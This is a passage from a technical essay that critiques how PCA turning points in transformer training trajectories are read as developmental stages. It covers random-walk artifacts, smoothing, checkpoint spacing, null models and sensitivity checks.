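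To find out, one could apply the rule at every checkpoint instead of only the promising ones. At each t, the centres of the osculating circles in the three planes give two estimates of every coordinate of Q, and the largest of the three disagreements is a simple measure of how badly the centres fit. (Where a plotted curve nearly stops, its osculating circle has a radius close to zero and a centre close to the curve, so cusps need no separate treatment.) Plotting this misfit over the whole run would show whether the reported forms correspond to deep, isolated minima or to a few dips among many.

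The misfit also gives a baseline for the timing. A match at one particular stage boundary is fairly surprising if 5 per cent of the checkpoints fall within the tolerance, but means little if 40 per cent do. Researchers should fix the tolerance before looking at the boundaries, since otherwise they can easily choose one that includes the convenient turns and excludes the rest.

Low misfit and slow movement tend to occur together, because v² appears in every disagreement. A second curve showing the speed in V would separate the forms where training slowed from those where the trajectory turned sharply without slowing.

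### Form potentials at arbitrary times

The form potentials need a control as well, because Hoogland and colleagues draw them for times they had already identified as forms and don't show what the potentials look like at other times. A simple control would be to pick, say, 100 evenly spaced times, solve the three linear equations for Q at each, and draw the potential around each of these points.

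The curve (t², t³, t) suggests what would happen (own derivation). Nothing special occurs at t = 1, but the equations give Q = (−25, 12, 20) and the squared distance to the curve is

t⁶ + t⁴ − 24t³ + 51t² − 40t + 1169.

The potential is 1158 at t = 1, and its first three derivatives there are zero. Between t = 0.5 and t = 1.5 the curve moves about 4 units, while its distance from Q stays between 34.03 and 34.05. A plot of the potential from t = −1 to t = 3 has a wide flat bottom centred on t = 1. Choosing t = 1.2 instead would give another Q and another flat bottom.

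The published potentials are not quite of this kind, because they measure distance in the full output space and Q is a point in V. By Pythagoras (own derivation),

E(t) = |γ(t) − Q|² + |r(t)|²,

where r is the part of the output vector, measured from the mean, that the three components leave out. The osculating sphere makes only the first term flat. The second contains 22 per cent of the total variance in both transformers, and nothing in Lemma B.4 controls it. A flat bottom in the full potential therefore carries some information beyond the lemma, because r must also be changing little, or changing in a way that happens to keep its length the same.

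The scale of the plot can hide a lot of movement, however, because squaring shrinks small distances relative to large ones. When the language model's trajectory is 127 units from a form, the potential is about 16,000. At 13 units, it is about 170, or 1 per cent as high. On a linear axis, the whole stretch within 13 units looks like the bottom of the curve, whatever the order of contact. Plotting the distance itself would make the comparison fairer.

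The reported widths also raise doubts. Hoogland and colleagues give each form a range of influence, which they mark on the potential. For the second language form, t₀ is step 17,700 and the range runs from 17,500 to 25,000, so it covers 200 steps before the contact and 7,300 after it. A quartic minimum rises equally fast on both sides, at least close to t₀. This lopsided range probably reflects slow movement after the turn more than high-order contact at it. The first language form's range is lopsided in the same direction, but the ranges of the last three regression forms are more even.

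To correct for speed, one can measure the width of each flat stretch by the distance the trajectory covers in V instead of by training steps. If the reported forms still have wider bottoms than those at nearly all of the 100 arbitrary times, they are unusual in a way the osculating sphere doesn't explain. If the widths are similar, the flat bottoms aren't evidence for forms.

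## Turning points that principal component analysis produces by itself

A random walk takes each step in an independent random direction, so it has no stages. In two dimensions it looks like a scribble, but in 10,000 dimensions, a plot of its first two principal component scores is a smooth arc that bends halfway through the run. Training trajectories often look much the same.

### The principal components of a random walk

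*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes random walks with many more dimensions than steps. Random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular to each other, so the steps of the walk are too. As a result, PCA gives nearly the same result for every walk. The score on component k follows a cosine that completes k half-cycles during the run, and component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

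To derive this, treat the steps as exactly perpendicular and give each one length one (own derivation). Let y(i) be the score of checkpoint i on a component with direction u and variance λ. Rearranging Cu = λu gives

u = (1/Tλ) Σⱼ y(j)(aⱼ − ā).

Between checkpoints i and i + 1, the score changes by u·(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ). The scores add up to zero, so the mean ā and the starting point drop out of the sum. The vector aⱼ includes the step from i to i + 1 only if j comes after i, and all its other steps are perpendicular to that one. Therefore

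y(i+1) − y(i) = S(i)/(Tλ), where S(i) = y(i+1) + … + y(T).

Subtracting the same equation for the previous checkpoint gives

y(i+1) − 2y(i) + y(i−1) = −y(i)/(Tλ).

This is a discrete version of the equation for a weight on a spring, which accelerates back towards its resting point in proportion to its displacement. The solutions are waves. Since S(0) and S(T) are both zero, the wave has to be flat at both ends, which leaves

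yₖ(i) ∝ cos(πk(i − ½)/T), with 1/(Tλₖ) = 2 − 2cos(πk/T).

When k is much smaller than T, the right-hand side is close to (πk/T)², so λₖ is proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, and dividing 1/k² by it gives component k's share of the variance, 6/(π²k²), which is 61, 15 and 7 per cent for the first three components.

The published proof is less direct, because it replaces the walk with one that returns to its start. Applied literally, that replacement would give waves with whole cycles, in pairs that explain equal variance, and each wave in the first pair would explain 30 per cent (own derivation). The paper's formula has half-cycles instead, which is correct for a walk with free ends, and it closely matches the paper's simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

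Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve. For the first two scores, this is part of a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and its vertex is at the midpoint of the run. The third score against the first makes an S-shape. The third against the second crosses itself and makes a loop. The fourth against the second runs along a parabola and back, like the curve (t², t⁴), so in a noisy plot it seems to reverse sharply at the midpoint. All the scores slow to a halt at both ends of the run, although the walk never slows.

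### Variance shares compared

The shares for the two transformers of Hoogland and colleagues are close to those of the walk, especially for the language model.

| Trajectory | First | Second | Third | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 17% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| Regression transformer | 65% | 8% | 5% | 22% |

The first three components capture 78 per cent of the language model's variance, but they capture 83 per cent of a random walk's. A few dominant components are therefore not evidence that training follows a few simple patterns.

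The regression transformer fits the walk less well, because its second component explains only half as much variance as the walk's. Adding a steady drift to the walk doesn't account for this. Drift adds variance mainly to the first component, and if it raises that component's share from 61 to 65 per cent, the second component's share falls only to about 14 per cent (own derivation). So this run was not an ideal walk, with or without drift. That doesn't show that it had stages, since a change in step size during training also alters the shares.

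### Trained networks with random-walk pictures

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also applied PCA to the parameters, rather than the outputs, from two real training runs. One run trained a linear model on small colour photographs. The other trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, which they first projected to 30,000 random dimensions. They recorded every step in three windows of 1,500 steps, at the start, middle and end of training, and sampled the whole run at regular intervals.

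In the middle of training, the plots for ResNet looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component explained more of the variance, as it would in a walk with drift. The linear model's trajectory was closer to an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards one point. In many dimensions, such a walk moves away from that point until the pull balances the randomness, then moves around at a nearly fixed distance from it. Over all of training, both models' trajectories looked like random walks with shrinking steps.

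ResNet reached a validation accuracy of 71 per cent, so it had clearly learned a great deal. PCA doesn't distinguish learning from a random walk, so *The purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post about the same effect, goes too far when it claims that a learning process that looks like a random walk isn't learning.

The post also describes a mistake the author made. The author and Nina Panickssery had plotted the top two principal components of a sampler, a noisy procedure for estimating the local learning coefficient. They saw smooth curves and concluded that the sampler was still drifting in some hidden direction, although their other measurements suggested that it was stable. The author later made the same plot for a pure random walk. In 5 dimensions the walk still looks random, but in 500 it appears to move steadily from left to right.

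### Why the second score has to turn

The bend in the second score doesn't depend on randomness at all. Suppose the first score rises throughout the run, as it does for any steady process (own derivation). PCA guarantees that the second score adds up to zero and is uncorrelated with the first:

Σ y₂(i) = 0 and Σ y₁(i)y₂(i) = 0.

The first condition means that y₂ takes both signs, so it changes sign at least once. Suppose it changes only once, from negative to positive, and let c lie between the values of y₁ at the checkpoints on either side of the change. Before the change, y₁ − c and y₂ are both negative, and afterwards both are positive, so the sum of (y₁ − c)y₂ is positive. But that sum equals Σ y₁y₂ − c Σ y₂, which is zero. A single change from positive to negative leads to the same contradiction.

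So the second score changes sign at least twice and must therefore turn at least once. The same applies to every later score, since each one sums to zero and is uncorrelated with the first. If a PCA plot shows the first score rising steadily and the second going up and then down, only the timing of that turn, not its existence, can be evidence of what the network learned.

Adding a constant drift to a random walk does not change its second score (own derivation). The drift rises in a straight line and passes through its mean at the midpoint of the run, while the second score is symmetric about the midpoint, so their product sums to zero. The second score therefore still turns halfway through the run, however strong the drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein write in a footnote that the first component picks out the drift and the others behave like a walk without it. The second score would then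 be a half-cycle cosine, which is incorrect because such a curve moves in one direction throughout and so cannot be uncorrelated with the first score.

### Phantom oscillations

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA can produce wave-like components from data that contain no oscillation. In their commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording attribute the waves to signals that are smooth in time or space, and to brief signals that occur at shifted times. They warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components.

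*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) explains how smoothness produces these turning points. If a path moves at a fairly even pace, the inner product of two checkpoints depends mainly on how far apart they are in time. Each row of the matrix of inner products is then roughly the row above it, shifted along by one. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves, and these eigenvectors are the score curves. The post attributes puzzling results in a 2016 paper on network training and a 1994 book on human genetics to the same cause.

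Konstantin (2012) demonstrated the effect of shifts by running PCA on 1,000 randomly shifted copies of a single vector. The leading components were sine and cosine waves.

Networks can produce shifted signals of this kind if their outputs all improve in the same way but at different times. Suppose each of 10,000 outputs switches once from 0 to 1, with the switching times spread evenly over the run (own derivation). The inner product of checkpoints i and j is the number of outputs that have switched by the earlier one, so it is proportional to the smaller of i and j. The same is true of a random walk measured from its start, because two positions share the steps taken up to the earlier one. PCA therefore gives the same cosines and variance shares for both, even though nothing in this network is random, no output reverses, and no moment is a stage boundary.

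### Real stages can produce the same picture

A network with genuine stages can also have these inner products (own derivation). Suppose it learns skills one after another, and each skill moves the output vector a distance of one in a new perpendicular direction. Suppose also that it spends equal time on each plateau, including those before the first skill and after the last. If the plateaus are numbered from zero, the network has i skills at plateau i, so the inner product for plateaus i and j is again the smaller of i and j. With one checkpoint per plateau, the matrix of inner products is exactly that of an ideal random walk, so the scores and variance shares are the same too.

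Extra checkpoints on each plateau only add dots at the existing positions. The exact formula for λₖ then gives the following shares, where T is the number of plateaus.

| Plateaus | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% | none |
| 5 | 65% | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 62% | 16% | 7% |
| Ideal walk with very many steps | 61% | 15% | 7% |

With ten plateaus, the shares are within about a percentage point of the random walk's. The language model's shares are therefore compatible with no stages, ten stages or many other histories.

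The smallest case is easy to check by hand (own derivation). A network with two skills visits (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The mean is (2/3, 1/3), both variances are 2/9 and the covariance is 1/9. The principal directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with variances 1/3 and 1/9, which gives 75 and 25 per cent. The scores are

- first: −0.71, 0, 0.71
- second: −0.24, 0.47, −0.24.

The score on the second principal component peaks on the middle plateau, after the first skill is complete and before the second begins. This turn marks a real stage boundary, even though PCA would have produced a turn anyway.

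Plateaus of unequal length don't change this. The covariance is the product of the time shares of the first and last plateaus, so it is always positive and the first score always rises. The second score must then change sign twice, so with only three positions, the middle one must have the opposite sign to the other two. But the variance shares depend heavily on the timing. If the middle plateau takes up 80 per cent of the run and the other two 10 per cent each, the shares are 56 and 44 per cent. If it takes up 10 per cent and the others 45 each, they are 91 and 9. A component's share therefore depends on how long the network spent in different places as well as how much it learned.

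In a longer staircase, too, every score turns only at plateaus, because the trajectory moves in a straight line between them. Along a straight line, a score can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same.

### The developmental clock

In the discussion under *The purposeful drunkard*, one commenter agrees that published papers have misread Lissajous curves, but argues that the extrema can still be meaningful. If a process develops in stages, PCA tends to make the first component a "developmental clock", which measures progress rather than training time. The second score, plotted against the first, then tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even when that is far from the middle of the run. The commenter conjectures that the second component splits the range of the first in half and that later components divide it further.

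The commenter reports seeing the pattern in several systems, but left the proof unfinished and advises readers to treat the idea with some skepticism. The commenter also says that a turn has no general connection to a phase transition.

The staircase supports part of the conjecture. With three plateaus, the second score always turns at the middle one, even if the network passes through it in the first 5 per cent of the run. But the second score of an ideal random walk also turns at the walk's midpoint, even though nothing happened there. With four equal plateaus, the second score has the same value on both middle ones (own derivation), so small differences in timing or size determine which boundary the turn marks. The clock idea therefore can't establish the stages, but it helps to interpret a turn once other evidence has established them.

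In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) read the first principal component score as development time because it follows the loss closely. They warn that turning points are not necessarily meaningful, and interpret those in the second score only because the loss on unfamiliar tasks, measured separately, reaches its minimum at the same times. They also single out the plot of the fourth score against the second, where one of their runs deviates sharply. An ideal random walk doubles back in the same plot. Their PCA combines many runs, so the formula for a single walk doesn't carry over exactly, but a sharp bend in that plot needs particularly careful interpretation.

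### When two scores turn together

An ideal walk does not explain everything in these plots, and in particular it doesn't produce cusps among the first three scores. To see why, let the steps have any lengths ℓᵢ but keep them perpendicular (own derivation). The earlier equation becomes

y(i+1) − y(i) = ℓᵢ²S(i)/(Tλ),

so a score turns where S changes sign. Since S(i) − S(i−1) = −y(i), it follows that

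S(i+1) − 2S(i) + S(i−1) = −ℓᵢ²S(i)/(Tλ).

This equation describes a vibrating string with both ends fixed and a bead of mass ℓᵢ² at each position i. A score's turning points are the nodes of the string, the places that stay still while the rest vibrates. The first mode of vibration has no nodes between the ends, the second has one and the third has two. The node of the second mode always lies between the two nodes of the third, a classical result about such strings.

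The first score therefore never turns, and the second and third turn at different places, except that a stretch of string without beads can contain a node of each. That stretch corresponds to a plateau in the trajectory, where the scores barely change and both can turn at the same position. With perpendicular steps, two of the first three scores can turn together only where the trajectory pauses or where the steps on either side are large compared with the rest of the run.

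For a constant-speed walk as long as the language model's 50,000-step run, the second score turns at step 25,000 and the third near steps 16,700 and 33,300. Hoogland and colleagues report their second form at step 17,700. Only the third score turns near that step, and the walk's third score would turn about 1,000 steps earlier anyway. Their first form, at step 7,000, is harder to dismiss because the model's second and third scores both turn near it.

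Even so, the coincidence depends on what counts as "near". Consider a walk that moves at constant speed for the first fifth of the run and then stops (own derivation). With t as a fraction of the run, each score is cos ωt up to t = 0.2 and constant afterwards. The equation for the change in the score gives tan(0.2ω) = −0.8ω where the walk stops, and its second and third solutions are 0.2ω = 4.77 and 7.89. Each score turns where ωt is a multiple of π. In a run of 50,000 steps, the second score therefore turns near step 6,600, and the third near steps 4,000 and 8,000. On a plot of the whole run, a reader might easily take the turns at 6,600 and 8,000 to be simultaneous.

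A turn in the first score is more informative than a turn in a later score, because a walk with perpendicular steps never produces one. The regression transformer's plot of its first two scores has a cusp, so the first score must have reversed there. Some later steps must therefore have undone earlier ones, unless noise or smoothing created the reversal.

### Null models

Researchers can test whether a plot is unusual by simulating processes without stages and analyzing them in the same way. Climate scientists faced this problem with singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which applies PCA to a time series and delayed copies of itself. *Monte Carlo SSA* tests the components against simulated noise, including noise added to a known trend. It found that the evidence for some slow oscillations in two historical temperature records had been considerably overestimated, although it did identify other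 oscillations.

For a training run, four simulations would be useful:

- A constant-speed random walk with the same number of dimensions and checkpoints as the data. *Spaghetti's Shadows* includes a few lines of Python for a walk of this kind.
- A walk with the real step lengths in their real order, but random directions.
- A walk with drift, with momentum, or with a pull towards one point, fitted to the data.
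- The real steps in shuffled order, which keeps the start and end of the trajectory but destroys any sequence of stages.

If the network really did pause between stages, the walk in the second simulation pauses at the same times and may turn there too. A match therefore shows only that the turns contain no more information than the speed of training does, and the stages may still be real.

A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* suggests a permutation test that resamples the data to break up its correlations. Shuffling the steps between checkpoints is better than shuffling the checkpoints themselves, which would remove all smoothness and let an ordinary random walk pass the test as easily as a real training run.

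The researcher should apply the same smoothing and PCA to each simulated run as to the real one, and should decide in advance what to count, such as the turns within 500 steps of boundaries that another method has already identified. If 300 of 1,000 simulated runs have at least as many of these turns as the real run, the real run's count is little evidence that its turns mark developmental stages.

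### Measurements that separate stages from drift

A staircase and a walk can have the same inner products, so they can't be told apart from their score curves when there is only one checkpoint per plateau. Checkpoints in between can distinguish them if they show how the trajectory gets from one position to the next.

The economists Onatski and Wang (2021) warn in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that a few factors can seem to explain most of the drift in a dataset when they don't. They recommend always comparing an analysis of the levels with one of the differences. For a training run, the levels are the output vectors aᵢ and the differences are the steps aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ.

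In an ideal walk with 5,000 checkpoints, the steps are perpendicular and equally long, so PCA of the differences between successive checkpoints gives each component about 0.02 per cent of the variance (own derivation). If the network instead learns ten equal skills in turn, each over many checkpoints, all the steps it takes while learning one skill are parallel, so ten components explain all the variance. Four processes compare as follows.

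| Process | Full speed | Angle between neighbouring steps | PCA of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal random walk | constant | 90° | spread evenly |
| Walk with steady drift | constant | below 90° | one larger component, unless centring removes it |
| Skills learned in turn | bursts and pauses | near 0° during a burst | about one component per skill |
| Outputs switching one by one | constant | 90° | spread evenly |

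Dwell time, or how long the trajectory stays in one place, is the most direct sign of a plateau. One could measure it as the share of the run in which the speed in the full space is below a tenth of its peak. If ten skills each take 1 per cent of the run to learn, this share is around 90 per cent. For a random walk with Gaussian steps in 10,000 dimensions, it is zero, because the step lengths vary by less than 1 per cent (own derivation). In real data, noise also makes neighbouring steps look less parallel than they are, so the angles need the same averaging over checkpoints as the speed.

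Averaging the squared distance between checkpoints over the whole run would hide the bursts, which only show up when speed is plotted against time. For a random walk, this average grows in proportion to the time between checkpoints. The same is true of a staircase with equal steps and plateaus, as long as the time between checkpoints is short compared with the run, because most intervals contain no step and a few contain a whole one.

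The first and last rows of the table are identical, so PCA can't distinguish those two processes. They can be distinguished by their individual outputs, which keep fluctuating in the first process but each move only once in the last. Training again with a different random seed also helps. The total displacements of two independent random walks in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.01 in magnitude, while the outputs of two networks that learn the same task should move in similar directions.

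## Checkpoint spacing, smoothing and the choice of outputs

To plot a training run as a curve, researchers must choose when to save checkpoints, how much to smooth the scores and which outputs to record. These choices can move a turning point or change its shape, and some can create a sharp point that wasn't there.

### Sharp points from sparse checkpoints

A plot joins the checkpoints with straight lines, so it can only turn at a checkpoint. If the trajectory follows an arc of radius R and moves a distance d along it between checkpoints, each line points d/R radians away from the previous one (own derivation). With d/R = 0.1, the corners are about 6 degrees each and the arc looks smooth. With d/R = 1, they are about 57 degrees each, so a right-angled bend has only one or two corners. With d/R = π, the plot jumps back and forth between two points, so steady circular motion looks like a series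 of reversals.

Olsson and colleagues saved their large models at step 32 and then each time the step number doubled. Those models pivoted in a window from about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. One checkpoint was at 2.1 billion tokens, the next was at 4.3 billion or later, and there were no others before 8.6 billion. At most one checkpoint therefore falls inside the window, so the pivot would have looked sharp whatever its true shape. The team warns that coinciding changes are less surprising with only 15 points in time.

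Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their language model every 10 steps, although most of their analysis used every hundredth step. They found a vertex where the earlier plots by Olsson and colleagues show a sharp point, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study's small number of checkpoints. This explanation fits the earlier study's large models but not its small ones, which were saved every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. The change took place between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens, so about 40 checkpoints cover it in the small models. The earlier study also differs in that it used losses instead of logits and fitted one plane to several models at once.

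A cleaner test is to keep every second checkpoint from the finely sampled run and plot it again. This roughly doubles the sharpest turning angle if the bend is rounded, but leaves it unchanged if the bend is a true corner.

### The schedule changes the plane

PCA counts every checkpoint equally, so a period with more checkpoints has more influence on the components. In the language model, the 33,000 steps after the last stage boundary contain 66 per cent of the evenly spaced checkpoints. On a logarithmic schedule starting at step 10, they would contain 13 per cent, and the first 900 steps would contain 53 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

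This can make a turn disappear. Suppose a network learns three skills, at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run (own derivation). Each skill moves the output vector a distance of one in a new perpendicular direction, so quickly that every checkpoint lies on a plateau. Let f₀, f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the shares of checkpoints on the four plateaus. The covariance between an earlier and a later skill is the share of checkpoints before the earlier one times the share after the later one. The inverse of this covariance matrix has the rows

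(1/f₀ + 1/f₁, −1/f₁, 0)

(−1/f₁, 1/f₁ + 1/f₂, −1/f₂)

(0, −1/f₂, 1/f₂ + 1/f₃).

The plane of the first two components leaves out the direction of least variance, which is the eigenvector of this inverse with the largest eigenvalue. On a linear schedule, the shares are 0.001, 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, and the missing direction is (0.994, −0.110, 0.001). On a logarithmic schedule starting at step 100, every share is 0.25 and the missing direction is (0.5, −0.71, 0.5). For each schedule, removing this direction from each skill's step gives the following results.

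| Schedule | Plotted lengths of the three steps | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.11, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.6° | 90° |
| Logarithmic | 0.87, 0.71, 0.87 | 55° | 55° |

Both turns are right angles in the full output space. On the linear schedule, however, the plotted trajectory is almost straight at the boundary between the first two skills, even though the checkpoints contain all the information about that boundary.

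Researchers often save checkpoints logarithmically because models change quickly early in training and storage is expensive. They can fit the plane as if the spacing were even by weighting each checkpoint in the mean and the covariance by the length of training it represents. But this doesn't restore detail in the long gaps late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues warn that such gaps can create illusory sharp points.

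### What smoothing does to a corner

Suppose a trajectory arrives along the first axis at unit speed, turns a right angle at t = 0 and leaves along the second axis at the same speed (own derivation). Smoothing with a Gaussian kernel replaces each point by a weighted average of its neighbours in time, where the weights follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ. Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative distribution. Averaging the velocities gives

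γ′ = (Φ(−t/σ), Φ(t/σ)) and γ″ = (−1, 1) φ(t/σ)/σ.

The determinant x′y″ − y′x″ is φ(t/σ)/σ, because the two values of Φ add up to one. At t = 0 it equals 1/(σ√(2π)), and the speed is 1/√2. The curvature there is

κ = (1/(σ√(2π))) / (1/√2)³ = 2/(σ√π),

so the radius is σ√π/2, or about 0.89σ. On either side of t = 0 the determinant falls and the speed rises, so this point is a vertex.

The data determine when the vertex occurs, but its radius comes entirely from the filter. The original corner had zero radius, and doubling σ makes the bend twice as wide. Smoothing is a second explanation for the difference between the two transformer studies, because it would have turned a real corner into a vertex however many checkpoints there were.

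If the path turns through an angle θ, the determinant at t = 0 is sin θ/(σ√(2π)) and the speed is cos(θ/2), so the radius of curvature is about 1.25σ cos²(θ/2)/sin(θ/2).

| Turn | Radius after smoothing | Speed at the vertex |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 4.5σ | 0.97 |
| 90° | 0.89σ | 0.71 |
| 150° | 0.09σ | 0.26 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 |

The trajectory kept its full speed in every row, so the slowdown comes from smoothing alone. If a point stays sharp under heavy smoothing, the scores nearly reversed there, but training did not necessarily pause.

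The timing is less reliable when the speed changes at the corner. If the trajectory leaves at v times its arrival speed, the curvature is proportional to

φ(t/σ) / (Φ(−t/σ)² + v²Φ(t/σ)²)^(3/2).

The curvature is greatest at t ≈ 0.55σ for v = 0.5 and at t ≈ 1.16σ for v = 0.2 (own derivation, solved numerically). The vertex therefore appears late when a fast change gives way to a slow one, as one would expect at the end of a stage. In these examples the delay is up to about one filter width.

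Smoothing also shrinks loops. For a circular path of radius R traversed at unit speed, it multiplies the radius by exp(−σ²/2R²) (own derivation), so a loop with R = σ shrinks to 61 per cent of its size and one with R = σ/2 to 14 per cent.

### Why a narrow filter isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to smooth less, but noise limits how far this can go, because computing curvature requires the first two derivatives of the scores and finding a vertex also requires the third.

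Suppose each checkpoint's score has an independent error of standard deviation s and the checkpoints are Δ apart (own derivation). After smoothing, the error in the k-th derivative has variance

s²Δ ∫ (g⁽ᵏ⁾)² dt,

where g is the Gaussian of width σ. The k-th derivative of g scales as σ to the power −(k + 1). Squaring it and integrating over a stretch of time proportional to σ gives σ to the power −(2k + 1). The standard deviation of the error is therefore proportional to σ to the power −(k + ½). Halving σ multiplies the error in the score by 1.4, in the acceleration by 5.7 and in the third derivative by 11.

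Noise also produces turning points. For a smooth random curve, Rice's formula gives the average number of zeros per unit of time as 1/π times the ratio of the derivative's standard deviation to the curve's. For the velocity of smoothed noise, this ratio is √1.5/σ (own derivation, from the same integral for k = 1 and k = 2), so a score of pure noise turns about once every 2.6σ. If halving σ doubles the number of turns, most of them probably come from noise.

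Real errors are not fully independent, because each checkpoint continues from the one before. If they accumulate like a random walk, the power is −(k − ½) instead. The error in the derivatives then grows more slowly as the filter narrows and shrinks more slowly as it widens.

### The smoothing in the 2024 experiments

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation rises from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000. For the regression transformer, it rises from 15 in the first stage to 60 halfway through the second. They don't give the units, but the regression run has one checkpoint every 100 steps, so a standard deviation of 15 steps would have had no effect. The unit is presumably the checkpoint, which would make the regression kernel's standard deviation 1,500 to 6,000 steps.

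The first regression form is hard to interpret at that filter width because it lies at step 2,500, less than two filter widths from the start of the run, and its reported range of influence is only 800 steps.

If the language model's widths are also in checkpoints, that filter widens from 500 to 1,600 steps. If it widens evenly, it is about 760 steps wide at step 7,000, where the first form lies. The nearest stage boundary is 500 steps away, less than one filter width. If the widths are in steps, the filter is only 76 steps wide at step 7,000, and the timing is much more precise.

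Hoogland and colleagues raise the possibility of smoothing artifacts. They respond in part that a form requires features in all three plots at once, but the plots share their scores, so smoothing affects them together. Agreement between the plots is good evidence that the trajectory turned, but it does little to show whether the turn was round.

The other part is that the form potentials have flat bottoms without any smoothing. However, the point Q from which they measure distance comes from the smoothed curve. For the unit-speed corner, the smoothed point at t = 0 is (−0.40σ, 0.40σ), and the centre of its osculating circle is (−1.03σ, 1.03σ) (own derivation). The squared distance from this centre to the original, unsmoothed corner is

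(|t| − 1.03σ)² + 1.05σ².

The potential at a corner has two shallow minima with a small peak between them. It stays at or below 2.1σ² over a stretch about 4σ long, and reaches about 82σ² at t = 10σ. On a plot of the whole run, this stretch looks like a flat bottom, and a wider filter makes it wider. A zoomed-in plot would show whether the published potentials have the small central peak.

### Choosing outputs and inputs

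The regression transformer outputs 80 numbers for each input sequence, but the loss function scores only eight of them as predictions. The other 72 change only because they depend on the same weights. A turn in the trajectory could therefore reflect a real change inside the network that doesn't affect its predictions. Repeating PCA with only the eight trained outputs, which gives vectors of 8,192 numbers, would show which turns reflect changes in the predictions.

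For a language model, the main choice is between logits, log-probabilities and probabilities. Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and another's from 0.4 to 0.6, each with all other logits fixed (own derivation). The rare token's logit rises by 2.3 and the common token's by 0.8, so the rare token has more influence when the outputs are logits. It has almost none when they are probabilities, because the changes are then 0.0009 and 0.2.

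The choice between logits and probabilities can also move a turning point. For example, if two tokens have logits t and −t²/8, each measured relative to the other possible tokens, the sum of the logits turns at t = 4, while the sum of the probabilities 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns at t ≈ 1.9 (own derivation). But if all the logits stop changing at the same moment, the probabilities do too.

Raw logits can also all drift up or down by the same amount without affecting the predictions. When Olsson and colleagues measured how strongly attention heads copy tokens, they first subtracted the mean logit. The same step would remove this drift from a trajectory.

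The choice of inputs also affects where turns appear. Inputs full of repeated phrases give more weight to the formation of induction heads than ordinary text does, so a researcher who picks them to find that stage makes a turn there more likely. A random sample fixed in advance avoids this bias, though it can still miss rare skills.

Some analysts divide each output by its standard deviation before PCA, which gives an output that only fluctuates as much weight as one that changed a great deal during training. Stretching one axis of the finished plot also moves vertices. A good default is therefore to leave both outputs and scores unscaled, and to treat scaling as another setting to vary.

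### A sensitivity check

The researcher records the time of each candidate boundary under the original settings, then changes one setting at a time and measures how far each boundary moves.

| Setting | Values to try | Result that supports the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint spacing | all, every 2nd, every 5th, every 10th | the time moves by less than the new spacing |
| Time weights | equal per step, equal per doubling | the turn appears with both |
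| Filter width | half, original, double | the time moves by much less than σ |
| Inputs | two random halves | both halves turn at the same time |
| Outputs | logits minus their mean, log-probabilities, probabilities | the turn appears with all three |

If the radius of a bend keeps shrinking in proportion to σ in the filter test, the data contain a corner too sharp to resolve. If the radius levels off as σ decreases, the value it settles at is the true radius of the bend.

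Each variation is worth running twice, once with the original plane and once with a new PCA. A turn that moves only with the new PCA depends on the axes, while one that moves in both runs depends on the data or the filter. Components can change sign or swap places in a new fit, so the researcher should match turns by time and by direction in output space rather than by component number.

Most of this needs only the saved output vectors. Log-probabilities also require the log of the summed exponentiated logits for each token, so that number is worth saving during the original evaluation.

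The result for each candidate turn is a range of times and the fraction of settings in which it appeared, for example "steps 6,600 to 7,300, in 11 of 12 settings". It also helps to vary two settings together, since a narrow filter may work well with all the checkpoints and fail with a tenth of them. Random-walk simulations should be tested with the same variations, because their turns can also be stable across settings.

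The boundary used for comparison also needs a range. Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect boundaries based on the local learning coefficient: the checkpoint intervals, the smoothing, whether the slope is taken against t or log t, and the tolerance for calling a slope flat. Their later version again smooths the curve, uses log t and applies a small threshold.

In the language model, the coefficient switches between rising and falling at steps 6,500 and 8,500, so its slope is zero there on either time axis. The coefficient rises both before and after steps 900 and 17,000, so whether these count as boundaries depends on the tolerance. In the regression run, relaxing the tolerance adds four candidate boundaries, and each makes a chance match with a turning point more likely.

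The regression run also has far fewer checkpoints for the coefficient (190) than for the trajectory (5,000). Around step 40,000, the evenly spaced coefficient checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, with only a few logarithmically spaced ones in between. The boundary at step 40,000 is 5,500 steps from the form at step 34,500, which is only slightly more than that spacing and less than the presumed filter width of 6,000 steps.

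## What the transformer experiments found

In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient to date the stage boundaries of two transformers, then compared those dates with the dates of forms in the same training runs. They count five of the six forms as support for a boundary. But they never specify how close to a boundary a form has to be, and the five range from 500 to almost 20,000 steps away.

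The language model has two layers with eight attention heads each. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, so changes in the learning rate can't explain the bends in its trajectory. The regression transformer trained for 500,000 steps on short sequences of examples (x, y), where x has four components and y = t·x plus noise. Each sequence has its own hidden vector t, called a task, and the model has to predict each y from the examples before it.

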